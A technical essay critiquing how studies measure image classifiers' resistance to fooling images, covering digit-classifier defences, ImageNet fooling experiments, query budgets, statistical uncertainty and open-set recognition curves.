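Spigler's networks had ReLU units in their hidden layers, while the networks in *Fitted Learning* had sigmoid units, whose output levels off at 0 and 1. Spigler retrained all three models with sigmoid units and attacked them at the 99% threshold.

| With sigmoid units | Plain network | COOL | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded accuracy at 99% | 98.39% | 96.55% | 96.58% |
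| Fooling rate at 99% | 91% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Average updates needed | 519.2 | 2,203.9 | – |

With ReLU units, the plain network was more accurate and COOL was harder to fool. With sigmoid units, the plain network was both more accurate and harder to fool. The difference in fooling was only nine trials out of 200, and a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time if the true rates were equal. Still, the only sign that COOL gave any protection here is that successful attacks on it took about four times as many updates.

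The autoencoder's result is more convincing here than at 99% with ReLU units. Its thresholded accuracy differed from COOL's by no more than three digits out of 10,000, but the attack fooled COOL in 191 trials and never fooled the autoencoder.

Spigler writes that thresholded accuracy was slightly higher with sigmoid units, but this is true only of COOL, which accepted 301 more correct digits than it did with ReLU units. The other two models accepted slightly fewer. The sigmoid version of COOL was easier to fool with this attack, even allowing for the extra digits it accepted. The ReLU version at the 90% threshold had a higher thresholded accuracy (98.1%) and a lower fooling rate (34.5%) than the sigmoid version at the 99% threshold.

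Spigler did not investigate why. One possible explanation is that sigmoid units cannot exceed 1, so a strange image can drive them to the same extreme values as a real digit, and COOL's output units then agree. ReLU units have no upper limit, so a strange image can produce hidden values unlike those of any digit, which makes the output units more likely to disagree.

Spigler thought the hidden units were the main reason his result differed from the 2016 one. They clearly matter a lot, but they do not explain the 47%. If they did, switching to sigmoid units should have brought his result closer to 47%, but it went from 42.5 percentage points below to 48.5 points above.

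Some other difference must therefore also matter. Spigler's convolutional layers had 32 and 64 filters, while the original ones had 20 and 50. He trained for exactly 100 passes through the data, while Kardan and Stanley used early stopping with a limit of 200 passes. He mentions both differences as possible causes but doesn't report testing either one separately.

The plain network's results also differ. In 2016 the attack needed fewer than 13 updates on average to fool it, but in the sigmoid retest it needed 519.2 at the same threshold and attack learning rate. The plain network has no COOL layer, so at least part of the discrepancy probably comes from the training or the attack.

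### Larger steps for the attacker

The attack's learning rate controls how far each update moves the generator's weights. Kardan and Stanley used 0.00001, and so did Spigler in his main test. He then raised it to 0.001, the rate he had used to train the classifiers, and repeated the attack at the 90% threshold.

The plain network now needed 2.66 updates on average, down from 63.5. COOL's fooling rate rose from 34.5% to 56.5%, or from 69 successful trials to 113, while the autoencoder's stayed at 0%. COOL's increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because 22 percentage points is more than four times the standard error of the difference.

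Changing the attack does not affect how a trained classifier treats clean digits, so if Spigler attacked the same COOL network in both tests, its thresholded accuracy was 98.1% each time. A reader who knew the model, the threshold, the accuracy and the step cap would still not know whether to expect a fooling rate of 34.5% or 56.5%.

The step cap therefore doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort, since 10,000 small updates may make less progress than 10,000 large ones. A real attacker could also try several learning rates and keep the best. Spigler reports results for two learning rates, which differ by a factor of 100, but uses the larger one only at the 90% threshold. COOL's 4.5% fooling rate at the 99% threshold comes from the smaller learning rate, so a better-tuned attack might well have fooled it more often.

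### Attacking the confidence score itself

Spigler also ran an adaptive attack at the 99% threshold. This time, the generator directly targeted the score used to accept or reject images, instead of the classifier's ordinary outputs.

For the autoencoder, this attack minimises

−log[c̃(x) × p(x)] = (α/D) × ‖r(x) − x‖ − log Γ(x) − log p(x)

where p(x) is the softmax output for the target class. The original attack minimised only the last term. The adaptive attack also looks for images that the autoencoder reproduces well, and it succeeded in 1% of trials, or two out of 200.

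Those two successes took 5,470.8 updates on average, so at least one took more than 5,000. With a cap of 5,000 updates, the fooling rate would have been at most 0.5%, and with a cap above 10,000 it might have been higher than 1%. Spigler does not report combining this attack with the larger learning rate.

Oddly, COOL's fooling rate fell from 4.5% to 0% under the adaptive attack. If the trained network was the same in both tests, it would still have accepted the nine images that fooled it in the main test, so the adaptive attack failed to produce any like them.

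The two attacks on COOL are also closer than they seem. Let y_1 to y_10 be the outputs of the target class's units. The original attack minimises L = −(1/10) × (log y_1 + … + log y_10). Working on COOL's confidence, the product of the scaled outputs, and ignoring the cap on each one, gives

−log[(10y_1) × … × (10y_10)] = 10L − 10 log 10

The second term is constant, so both attacks should push the generator in the same direction, but the adaptive attack should push ten times as hard. By this calculation, the adaptive attack should have fooled COOL at least occasionally.

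A numerical problem could explain the failure. If each unit outputs 0.0001, the scaled outputs are 0.001 and their product is 10^−30. Software often replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum before taking the logarithm, and the generator would then get no signal about how to change the input. This is a guess about Spigler's code, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat COOL's 0% as evidence that it withstands adaptive attacks.

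Spigler concludes that his system "significantly outperforms the other models" even under this attack. His figures support that for thresholded accuracy but not for fooling. COOL had the lower fooling rate, though a difference of two trials could easily be luck.

### Fooling images that look like digits

Spigler also trained the autoencoder model with heavy L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and so limits how complex a function the network can learn. Against this model, the adaptive attack produced an accepted image in every trial, after an average of 6,500.3 updates. At face value, the fooling rate rose from 1% to 100%.

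But the images closely resembled real digits, so Spigler did not count them as fooling. A classifier that accepts an image as a 3 only if it looks like a 3 is working correctly. He took the result as a sign that the model had learned a tight boundary around the digits.

An automatic count of accepted images cannot show this difference. It would rank the regularised model as the worst of the three, although that model may have been the hardest to fool. Someone has to look at the images, preferably without knowing which model accepted them, and the fooling rate should include only those that people fail to recognise. Borderline images will need a rule, since one person may see a 3 in a smudge and another may see nothing.

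The regularised model's thresholded accuracy was 87.84%, compared with 96.8% without the heavy regularisation. That is nearly 900 fewer correct digits in 10,000, a large loss for preventing two successful attacks in 200.

Spigler used the same strength of regularisation for all three models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. At the 99% threshold, COOL and the autoencoder both had a fooling rate of 0%, but their thresholded accuracies were 65.3% and 64.87%. The plain network had a thresholded accuracy of 89.27% and a fooling rate of 30.5%. At the 90% threshold, the fooling rates of COOL and the autoencoder were still 0%, and their accuracies were 87% and 77.8%. The autoencoder therefore did not have the advantage over COOL on clothing that it had on handwritten digits.

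### Two autoencoders in one row

The autoencoder's results at 90% and 99% come from different settings. On MNIST, Spigler set α, the sensitivity to reconstruction error, to 20 for the 90% test and to 3 for the 99% test.

Suppose the softmax output is close to 1 and the curvature factor Γ is exactly 1. With 784 pixels, an image passes threshold t if its reconstruction error is at most

−784 × ln(t) / α

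| | α = 20 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error accepted at 90% | 4.1 | 27.5 |
| Largest error accepted at 99% | 0.39 | 2.6 |

Spigler's published results correspond to the 4.1 and the 2.6. If he had kept α at 20, the limit at 99% would have been 0.39, which is a typical difference of about 0.014 per pixel. Few reconstructions of handwritten digits are likely to be that close to the originals, so thresholded accuracy would probably have collapsed.

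If he had kept α at 3, the limit on reconstruction error at the 90% threshold would have been 27.5. The largest possible error between two 784-pixel images with values from 0 to 1 is 28, so the reconstruction check would have rejected almost nothing. Apart from the curvature term, the system would have behaved much like a plain network, which the attack fooled in every trial at the 90% threshold.

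The small drop in the autoencoder's thresholded accuracy, from 98.11% to 96.8%, therefore shows that Spigler could find a suitable setting for each threshold, not that a single system is insensitive to the threshold.

Adjusting a system to the threshold its operator plans to use is reasonable, but Spigler reports no such adjustment for COOL, which has a similar control, the softness exponent. A softness of about 0.095 turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.99. With that setting, COOL would accept the same images at the 99% threshold as it accepted at 90% in the main test. Its thresholded accuracy would rise from 93.54% to 98.1%, and its fooling rate from 4.5% to 34.5%.

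COOL's lower accuracy at the 99% threshold is therefore partly a result of not adjusting softness. A fairer test would adjust both models on separate validation digits until they accepted the same share of correct answers before attacking them.

### What the average number of updates leaves out

A failed trial shows only that 10,000 updates were not enough. The attack might have succeeded later or not at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. When computing an average, some researchers leave the failures out, and others count each one as if it had succeeded at update 10,000.

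*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports both averages for attacks that slightly alter small photographs, with a cap of 10,000 queries. The simplest attack always follows the direction suggested by a substitute network. A more careful version considers the opposite direction when the suggested one does not help. In one test on CIFAR-10, successful attacks averaged 152 queries with the simple version and 490 with the careful one, so the simple version looks three times as fast.

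But the simple version's average was low because it succeeded mainly on images that were easy to attack. It succeeded on only 39.8% of the images, while the careful version succeeded on 90%. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages are 6,077 for the simple version and 1,442 for the careful one.

Spigler's averages almost certainly leave out failures, but it is unclear whether the 2016 average for COOL, given as more than 5,000 updates, includes them. There were 106 failures in 200 trials, and at 10,000 updates each, they alone would contribute 5,300 to the average. If the successes took about as long as in Spigler's main test at 99%, the combined average would be about 5,450, which fits the published description.

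Spigler noted that his COOL network needed far fewer updates than the original, but a difference in how the two studies counted updates could explain much of the gap. The counting method also affects what we can infer about a higher cap in 2016. If successes alone averaged more than 5,000 updates, many came late, and a higher cap would probably have pushed the fooling rate above 47%. If they averaged a few hundred, most came early, and a higher cap might have changed little.

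Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, discuss the same problem for random searches that always return a correct answer but take an unpredictable time to find it. They estimate how long it takes to get one success if every failed run is followed by a new one. With k successes in n trials, the estimate is

average updates in successful trials + [(n − k) / k] × step cap

Applying this to Spigler's results for COOL gives very different impressions of the same tests:

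| COOL test | Fooling rate | Average over successes | Average with failures as 10,000 | Updates per success, with new starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 99% threshold | 4.5% | 313 | 9,564 | about 213,000 |
| Sigmoid, 99% threshold | 95.5% | 2,204 | 2,555 | about 2,700 |
| ReLU, 90%, learning rate 0.00001 | 34.5% | 239 | 6,632 | about 19,200 |
| ReLU, 90%, learning rate 0.001 | 56.5% | 878 | 4,846 | about 8,600 |

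By the last column, which includes updates spent on failed trials, the ReLU network at 99% is almost 80 times as hard to fool as the sigmoid network. The average over successes alone makes it look about seven times as easy. With the larger learning rate, the attack needed less than half as many updates per success when failed trials are included, even though the average over successes rose from 239 to 878. The faster attack succeeded in 44 more trials, which were probably difficult ones that took longer.

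These estimates assume that every new start has the same chance of success. That is doubtful when the trials cover ten digits, because some may be nearly impossible to imitate. The estimates also depend on the cap on updates. All nine successes against the ReLU network at 99% came within about 2,800 updates, so an attacker who gave up at 3,000 would need about 64,000 updates per success instead of 213,000.

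### A curve instead of an average

Hoos and Stützle recommend recording when each success happened and plotting the share of all trials that had succeeded by each step. For a fooling test, the curve is

F(t, s) = (trials that pass threshold t within s updates) / M

where M counts every trial, including the failures. The curve gives the fooling rate for any cap up to the largest one tested. Its shape near the end is informative too. If it is still rising at 10,000 updates, a higher cap would probably raise the fooling rate, and if it has been flat for thousands of updates, a higher cap would probably make little difference.

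Two curves can also cross, so which search does better can depend on where the experimenter stops. In one example from Hoos and Stützle, one search does better than another up to about 120 steps but never gets beyond a success rate of about 9%, while the other keeps improving.

The sigmoid results suggest a crossing of this kind. Successful attacks took an average of 519.2 updates against the plain network and 2,203.9 against COOL, but by 10,000 updates COOL had a slightly higher fooling rate. With a cap of 1,000 updates, COOL would probably have looked safer.

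Such curves are common in research on attacks that query a classifier. *Square Attack* (2019) includes them for large photographs, and one rival attack levels off while others keep improving. *GRAPE* (2026) reports success as the query budget grows, because time and the cost of queries may limit how many an attacker can make.

Fooling tests could use the same trials for several thresholds. The attack would continue after reaching 90%, and the experimenter would record the update at which the image first passed each threshold, such as 90%, 95% or 99%. That would give one curve per threshold with little extra computation, provided the model's settings stayed the same. Separate curves for each digit would also help, because a combined curve that flattens at 50% could mean that half the digits are easy and the other half are impossible.

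### How much 200 trials can show

The attack fooled the network in 9 of 200 trials, or 4.5%. Its true fooling rate against that network could reasonably be anywhere from about 2.4% to 8.3% (95% Wilson interval).

If the true fooling rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that the attack fails 200 times in a row is (1 − p)^200. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, and to 2.5% when p is about 1.8%, which are the usual upper limits for a one-sided and a two-sided interval respectively. A model that was never fooled in 200 trials could therefore still be fooled once in every 60 or 70 attempts.

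| Test at the 99% threshold | Successes in 200 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| COOL, 2016 | 94 | 40% to 54% |
| COOL with ReLU units, 2017 | 9 | 2.4% to 8.3% |
| COOL with sigmoid units, 2017 | 191 | 91.7% to 97.6% |
| Autoencoder, adaptive attack | 2 | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Autoencoder, original attack | 0 | 0% to 1.8% |

The autoencoder's intervals overlap, so the trials do not establish that the adaptive attack is stronger. COOL's three intervals are far apart, so chance cannot explain the differences between them.

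The uncertainty is much larger for a single digit. In 2016, all 20 trials for the digit 1 failed, but the true fooling rate for that digit could still be as high as about 14%. The nine successes in 2017 could have been spread over several digits, or all could have come from the 20 trials for one digit, giving it a fooling rate of 45%.

None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs. Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data end up different, and one may be easier to fool. Running 200 attacks on one network measures that network's fooling rate precisely but doesn't show how another would do. Spigler averaged his open-set recognition results over ten runs but reports no repeated training for the fooling test.

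Some of the gap between 4.5% and 95.5% could therefore come from differences between individual networks rather than from the type of unit. Such differences probably can't explain all 91 percentage points, but they could more easily explain the smaller gaps. COOL depends on its output units starting with different weights and staying different, so its fooling rate may vary more between training runs than a plain network's.

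Spreading the same number of attacks over more networks would give a more precise estimate of the average fooling rate. If fooling rates average 30% across training runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, attacking one network 200 times estimates that average with a standard error of about 10.5 points, nearly all of it from the choice of network. Attacking ten networks 20 times each, twice per digit, cuts the standard error to about 4.5 points. The experimenter has to train nine more networks, which takes little compute for handwritten digits, and can also measure thresholded accuracy on each of them.

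## Fooling ImageNet classifiers: how the query budget changes the result

The query budget can also determine the result for classifiers that sort photographs. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues tried to fool one with images resembling static but failed for most classes. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues repeated the search with about six times as many queries and fooled the same type of network on nearly every class.

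Nguyen and colleagues used a copy of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. This copy classifies 57.4% of ordinary photographs correctly.

### Static and patterns

As with digits, the 2014 search altered copies of the best images found so far. Nguyen and colleagues ran it with two image encodings. With direct encoding, the search alters pixel values independently, so the images usually look like static. With patterned encoding, it alters a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. This produces stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

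After 5,000 generations (rounds of search), the patterned images had a median confidence of 88.11%. The direct images had a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations and passed a 99% threshold for 45 of the 1,000 classes, a fooling rate of 4.5%. A reader in 2014 could reasonably have concluded that static seldom fools an ImageNet classifier.

### What a threshold would have cost

Nguyen and colleagues also measured AlexNet's confidence on the 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The median was 60.3% overall, 86.7% for correct answers and 33.7% for wrong ones. They wanted to show that fooling images score about as high as real ones, but these figures also give one point on AlexNet's accuracy curve. Half of the correct answers had a confidence of at least 86.7%, so thresholded accuracy there is half of AlexNet's overall accuracy of 57.4%, or about 28.7%.

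A threshold of 88.11% would therefore have been a poor defence against the patterned images. It would have stopped only about half of them, and AlexNet would have given an accepted, correct answer for fewer than 29 photographs in 100. The same threshold can be much stricter for photographs than for digits, since Spigler's plain digit network still had a thresholded accuracy of 99% at a 99% threshold.

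### Six times as many queries

Gupta and colleagues ran both searches on AlexNet and two newer networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, using five random seeds and all 1,000 target classes. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate.

A query shows the classifier one image, and the budget per class is the total number of queries divided by the 1,000 classes. The 2014 settings allow 2,000 queries per class for patterned images and 8,000 for direct ones. With these budgets, AlexNet's medians were 90.81% for patterned images and 25.89% for direct ones, close to the original results. Gupta and colleagues then allowed 50,000 queries per class for both.

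| Direct encoding | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median confidence, 8,000 queries | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Median confidence, 50,000 queries | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Mean confidence, 8,000 queries | 37.83% | 35.02% | 93.49% |
| Mean confidence, 50,000 queries | 93.76% | 71.52% | 99.13% |
| Success rate, 8,000 queries | 65.40% | 81.34% | 100% |
| Success rate, 50,000 queries | 99.14% | 96.44% | 100% |

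The median was 99.91%, so at least half of AlexNet's classes passed a 99% threshold, compared with 4.5% in 2014. The longer run took 1.92 hours instead of 0.42.

The larger budget also reversed two comparisons. At 8,000 queries, patterned images were far better than direct images at fooling AlexNet, but at 50,000 their median confidence rose only to 99.15%, slightly below that of the direct images. AlexNet also looked slightly harder to fool than ResNet-50 at 8,000 queries, by both median confidence and success rate, but was clearly easier to fool at 50,000.

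ResNet-50's 79.51% is also only what the attack reached before its step cap, so a longer run or a different attack could exceed it. Gupta and colleagues devised a simpler attack, SPOOF, which starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel, and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. With the same 50,000 queries, SPOOF reached a median of 98.02% on ResNet-50 while altering about 1% of the pixels.

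The longer of the two direct runs had 50,000 generations instead of 20,000, and it also tested 1,000 images per generation instead of 400. The number of images per generation may matter a lot, because the 2014 search altered 10% of an image's numbers at first and halved that rate every 1,000 generations. An image had 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 pixels with three values each). After 15,000 generations, an alteration would change fewer than one of them on average, and by generation 20,000 only about one new image in 50 would differ from its parent.

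If Gupta and colleagues kept that schedule, the last 30,000 generations did almost nothing, and most of the improvement came from testing more images early. A flat curve at the end of such a search may then mean the search has stopped trying anything new, even though the classifier is still easy to fool.

### What counted as success

Gupta and colleagues define their success rate as the share of target classes fooled within the query budget. They don't state any minimum confidence for an image to count as fooling the classifier, but their results put an upper limit on it. With 8,000 queries, the direct search succeeded on 81.34% of classes for ResNet-50, at a median confidence of 28.67%. If there was a minimum, more than half the classes reached it, so it was at most 28.67%. AlexNet's results lower that limit to 25.89%.

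An image probably counted as fooling the classifier as soon as the target class had the highest probability. With 1,000 classes, that probability could in principle be barely above 0.1%.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, explicitly state a rule of this kind. They stopped each attack as soon as the target class ranked first, however uncertain the network was, and counted it as a failure if this hadn't happened after 500 steps. The rule suited their purpose because they wanted the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. Starting from random noise, one version of their attack reached at least 99% of the 1,000 classes on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. An operator with a 90% threshold can't determine from those figures how many of the images would be accepted.

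The difference can be very large. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same ImageNet network from different random weights, and showed each copy the fooling images evolved against the other. The copies chose the same class for 64.4% of the images, but both had at least 99% confidence in that class for only 6.1%. (Some of the images may not have reached 99% even on the network they were evolved to fool.)

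### Medians hide the difficult classes

SPOOF fooled AlexNet almost completely on many classes and did much worse on others. The median fooling confidence was 96.85%, but the mean was 75.42%. The upper half of the classes must average at least 96.85%, so the lower half can average no more than about 54%.

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues found that their patterned images scored poorly on a block of 130 dog and cat classes, perhaps because an image has to suggest one breed without also suggesting similar ones. An already high median can stay almost the same even if the search fails on every class in a group that size.

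Gupta and colleagues did not report SPOOF's fooling rate against AlexNet at confidence thresholds of 90% or 99%, but the mean and median confidence limit what it could be. If each class counts as one trial, the fooling rate at 99% cannot exceed 50%, because the median is below 99%. At 90%, it must be between 50% and 80%. The upper half of the classes contributes at least 48.4 points to the mean of 75.42, which leaves about 27 points, enough to bring at most another 30% of the classes up to 90%. The published success rate is 89.12%.

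For ViT-B/16, SPOOF's mean confidence was 99.41%, so at least 94% of classes must have passed 90%. The two networks' published success rates differ by 11 points, but at a 90% threshold the gap is at least 14 points and could be much larger.

The choice between mean and median can change which network looks safer. In the direct search with 8,000 queries, ResNet-50 has a higher median than AlexNet but a lower mean.

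### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues had already tried a "none of these" class, which Kardan and Stanley doubted would work. They added 9,000 patterned fooling images to the training set as a 1,001st class, trained a new AlexNet, and attacked it with a new search. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The same approach failed on handwritten digits, where the median confidence was above 97% in all but two of 14 rounds of retraining, each with new fooling images.

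Gupta and colleagues used 10,000 training images for the extra class and retrained only the final layer of each network. The table gives median fooling confidence before and after retraining.

| Attack and queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, 2,000 | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct, 50,000 | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
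| SPOOF, 50,000 before and 150,000 after | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

The results in the SPOOF row come from different query budgets. Gupta and colleagues tripled the limit for the retrained networks because confidence was still rising at 50,000 queries, so the increases don't show that retraining made the networks easier to fool. They reasonably conclude that retraining delayed SPOOF without preventing it, but the delay isn't visible in the final medians.

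Retraining clearly helped in one case, the direct search on ResNet-50, where the success rate also fell from 96.44% to 35.40%. With patterned images on the same network, the search succeeded for fewer classes after retraining, with the success rate falling from 87% to 82.34%, but median confidence rose from 51.62% to 60.05%.

For patterned images on AlexNet, the median fell by 76 points in the 2014 study and by only 7 in the 2025 study. A likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network in 2014, which took about ten days, while Gupta and colleagues trained only a new final layer. A new final layer can only recombine features that the network has already learned, and those features may not separate fooling images from photographs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining "offers no meaningful resilience", which is too broad given the 2014 result.

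### No accuracy at any threshold

Gupta and colleagues report that ordinary validation accuracy returned to its baseline within ten passes through the training data. They don't give the number, and they don't report accuracy at any threshold, before or after retraining. Nguyen and colleagues give error rates without a threshold and measured confidence on real photographs only for the original AlexNet.

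The fall from 88.1% to 11.7% is so large that it probably reflects real protection, but without thresholded accuracy we can't tell how many correct answers the retrained network would still give at a useful threshold. The extra class takes a share of the softmax total, and it may do so for real photographs too. That would lower thresholded accuracy even if ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

The same problem affects another defence from 2014. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of three different networks, and the search still found images with an average confidence above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, a fooling rate of 23.1%. But averaging also lowers confidence on any real photograph that the networks disagree about.

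The results also don't show that ResNet-50 is a safer choice than ViT-B/16 at a given threshold, since ResNet-50 may also be less confident about real photographs. The trained networks came from PyTorch's torchvision library, which offers two versions of ResNet-50, with accuracies of 76.130% and 80.858%. Gupta and colleagues don't say which they attacked. A user's forum post, *Significant Differences in the Confidence scores across IMAGENET1K_V1 and IMAGENET1K_V2 ResNet50*, suggests that the two versions differ in confidence, so the choice would matter for any fixed threshold.

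The training method can greatly change how many inputs a classifier must reject to meet an error target. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network to give the correct class slightly less than the full probability. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) tested ImageNet networks with a target of 1% error among accepted answers. Every network trained with label smoothing had to reject nearly all photographs to meet that target. Label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that researchers often use it without mentioning it in their papers.

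Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to how accurate a classifier is when it can reject inputs. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares 523 ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer had a selective accuracy of 99% at 47% coverage, which is a thresholded accuracy of about 46.5%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage, although its ordinary accuracy was higher than that of a small transformer that stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%.

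Some vision transformers did better than every other type of network in that comparison. ViT-B/16 could therefore be both the easiest of the three networks to fool and the one that keeps the most correct answers at a strict threshold. But we can't conclude this from architecture alone either, because Hekler (2025) found convolutional networks consistently better calibrated than transformers in some domains.

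Gupta and colleagues could have measured the missing accuracy at every threshold with one pass through ImageNet's validation set. The set has 50,000 photographs, so the pass would have taken only as many queries as they allowed for a single target class in a single run.

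## Open-set recognition: plotting the whole curve instead of two thresholds

Spigler measured accuracy and fooling at two thresholds. In open-set recognition, a classifier must label inputs from the classes it knows and reject everything else. Researchers in that field plot accuracy against wrongly accepted inputs at every threshold.

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) divides the classes a system may be given into three groups. For a digit classifier, the known classes are the ten digits. Known unknowns are classes, such as letters, that can be used in training as examples of what to reject. Unknown unknowns are all other classes, which the network is given only during testing.

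### The open-set classification rate curve

The test set contains N_K images from known classes and N_U images from unknown classes. For each threshold t, Dhamija and colleagues compute two rates:

CCR(t) = (known images labelled correctly with confidence ≥ t) / N_K

FPR(t) = (unknown images given any label with confidence ≥ t) / N_U

The correct classification rate (CCR) is accuracy on the known classes at a given acceptance threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is like a fooling rate, but measured on unknown images instead of attack trials. Plotting CCR against FPR at all thresholds gives the open-set classification rate curve, which Dhamija and colleagues adapted from a similar curve in face recognition.

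This example reuses the ten clean inputs from the first worked example, where the eight correct answers had confidences of 0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.70. It adds ten unknown images, to which the classifier gives confidences of 0.997, 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.72, 0.65, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Thresholded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
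| 0.7 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.998 | 0% | 20% |

Each row is one point on the curve. An operator who can tolerate a 20% false positive rate gets 60% accuracy, and one who can tolerate no false positives gets 20% accuracy.

### Changing the confidence scale

Suppose the classifier reported each confidence raised to the power k. At a fixed threshold of 0.99, both rates would change:

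| Reported confidence | False positive rate at 0.99 | Thresholded accuracy at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| c^0.1 | 40% | 70% |
| c | 10% | 40% |
| c^10 | 0% | 10% |

All three have the same curve, even though at a threshold of 0.99 one is accurate but accepts many unknowns and another accepts no unknowns but hardly any digits either. A threshold of t on c^k accepts the same images as a threshold of t^(1/k) on c, so the rescaling only changes which threshold corresponds to each point on the curve. The same is true of any rescaling that keeps the order of the confidences, including COOL's softness exponent.

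A fair comparison therefore sets each model's threshold separately so that the models match on one of the two rates, then compares them on the other. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) fixes a false positive rate, finds the threshold at which each method reaches it, and compares accuracies there. One can also match accuracies and compare false positive rates. Spigler's 90% test on digits came close to this by luck, because COOL and the autoencoder had almost the same thresholded accuracy.

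*Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) compares models at matched false positive rates on simulated patients. The models had to diagnose 160 common diseases and reject 160 others with similar symptoms. At a false positive rate of 10%, an ordinary network correctly diagnosed 74.8% of the patients with common diseases, and a network with an extra "none of the above" class diagnosed 79.3%. At 30%, the figures were 93.4% and 95.8%. The standard deviations over three random choices of the diseases used as known unknowns were at most 0.23 points, so the extra class gave a real advantage at both rates. A false positive rate of 10% is high for medicine, since one in ten patients with an unlisted disease would get a wrong diagnosis.

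### Two plots that can mislead

Dhamija and colleagues proposed their curve because they found faults in the alternatives, including a plot of accuracy against the confidence threshold. Other researchers had used that plot to test an ensemble of small digit networks on unknown images. It treats unknown images as one more class, so the accuracy it shows depends on how many the test contains. In the example above, the classifier accepts eight known and four unknown images at a threshold of 0.9, and gets seven of the twelve right, or 58%. With 100 unknown images and the same spread of confidences, it would get seven of 48 right, or 15%. Thresholded accuracy and the false positive rate would still be 70% and 40%.

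The accuracy plot also depends on the confidence scale. Dhamija and colleagues squared the ensemble's confidences on digits and on NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. The squared version looked better than the original on the accuracy plot, although it was the same ensemble, while the open-set curve was identical for both.

They also objected to the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Using results from a contest to predict clicks on advertisements, they showed that the algorithm with the largest area was hardly ever the best at a given level of recall. At a precision of 0.8, a second algorithm with a smaller area had better recall. A third algorithm had the same area as the second but could not exceed a precision of 0.5.

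### The choice of unknown images

Dhamija and colleagues tested a plain digit network and one trained with their Objectosphere method, which uses letters as known unknowns. The method trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over the ten digits when the input is a letter. It also pushes the network's internal response towards zero for letters and above a minimum for digits. The table gives thresholded accuracy on digits at four false positive rates.

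| Unknown images | Network | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | Plain | 0% | 0% | 7.8% | 90.1% |
| Devanagari characters | Objectosphere | 73.5% | 91.1% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Plain | 76.8% | 86.2% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Objectosphere | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The plain network looks usable on both sets of unknowns at a false positive rate of 10%. At 1%, it still accepts and correctly labels 92.9% of digits when the unknowns are photographs, but only 7.8% when they are handwritten characters from another script. The curve therefore depends on the unknown images as well as the model, and an easy set can make almost any model look good.

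The ranking can also change along the curve. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the known classes and pictures of house numbers as the unknowns, a network with an extra class for unknowns beat Objectosphere at 0.01%, by 20.1% to 18.6%. Objectosphere led at 0.1% and 1%, and the extra-class network led again at 10%.

The far left of such a curve depends on very few images. The Devanagari set has 10,032 images, so a false positive rate of 0.01% allows the network to accept only one. If the network gave one more Devanagari character a high confidence, the accuracy at that rate could change a lot. The smallest set in the paper has 4,500 images, and Dhamija and colleagues give no result for it at 0.01%, which would allow less than half an image.

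### Scores that reach 1

On ImageNet, some curves stop well before a false positive rate of 0.01%. Softmax confidence can never equal 1 in theory, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1 when the top raw score exceeds a single competing score by about 17 or more. Two images with margins of 20 and 40 then have the same confidence, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other.

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 151 ImageNet classes and tested it on 164 similar ones. No threshold brought the plain network's false positive rate down to 1%, so more than 82 of the 8,200 unknown images must have had a confidence that rounded to 1.

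Using the largest raw score as the confidence avoids the rounding. On the same network, it gave a thresholded accuracy of 21.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. But this is a different confidence score with a different curve, and at a false positive rate of 10% its accuracy was 51.9%, slightly worse than the 54.0% for softmax.

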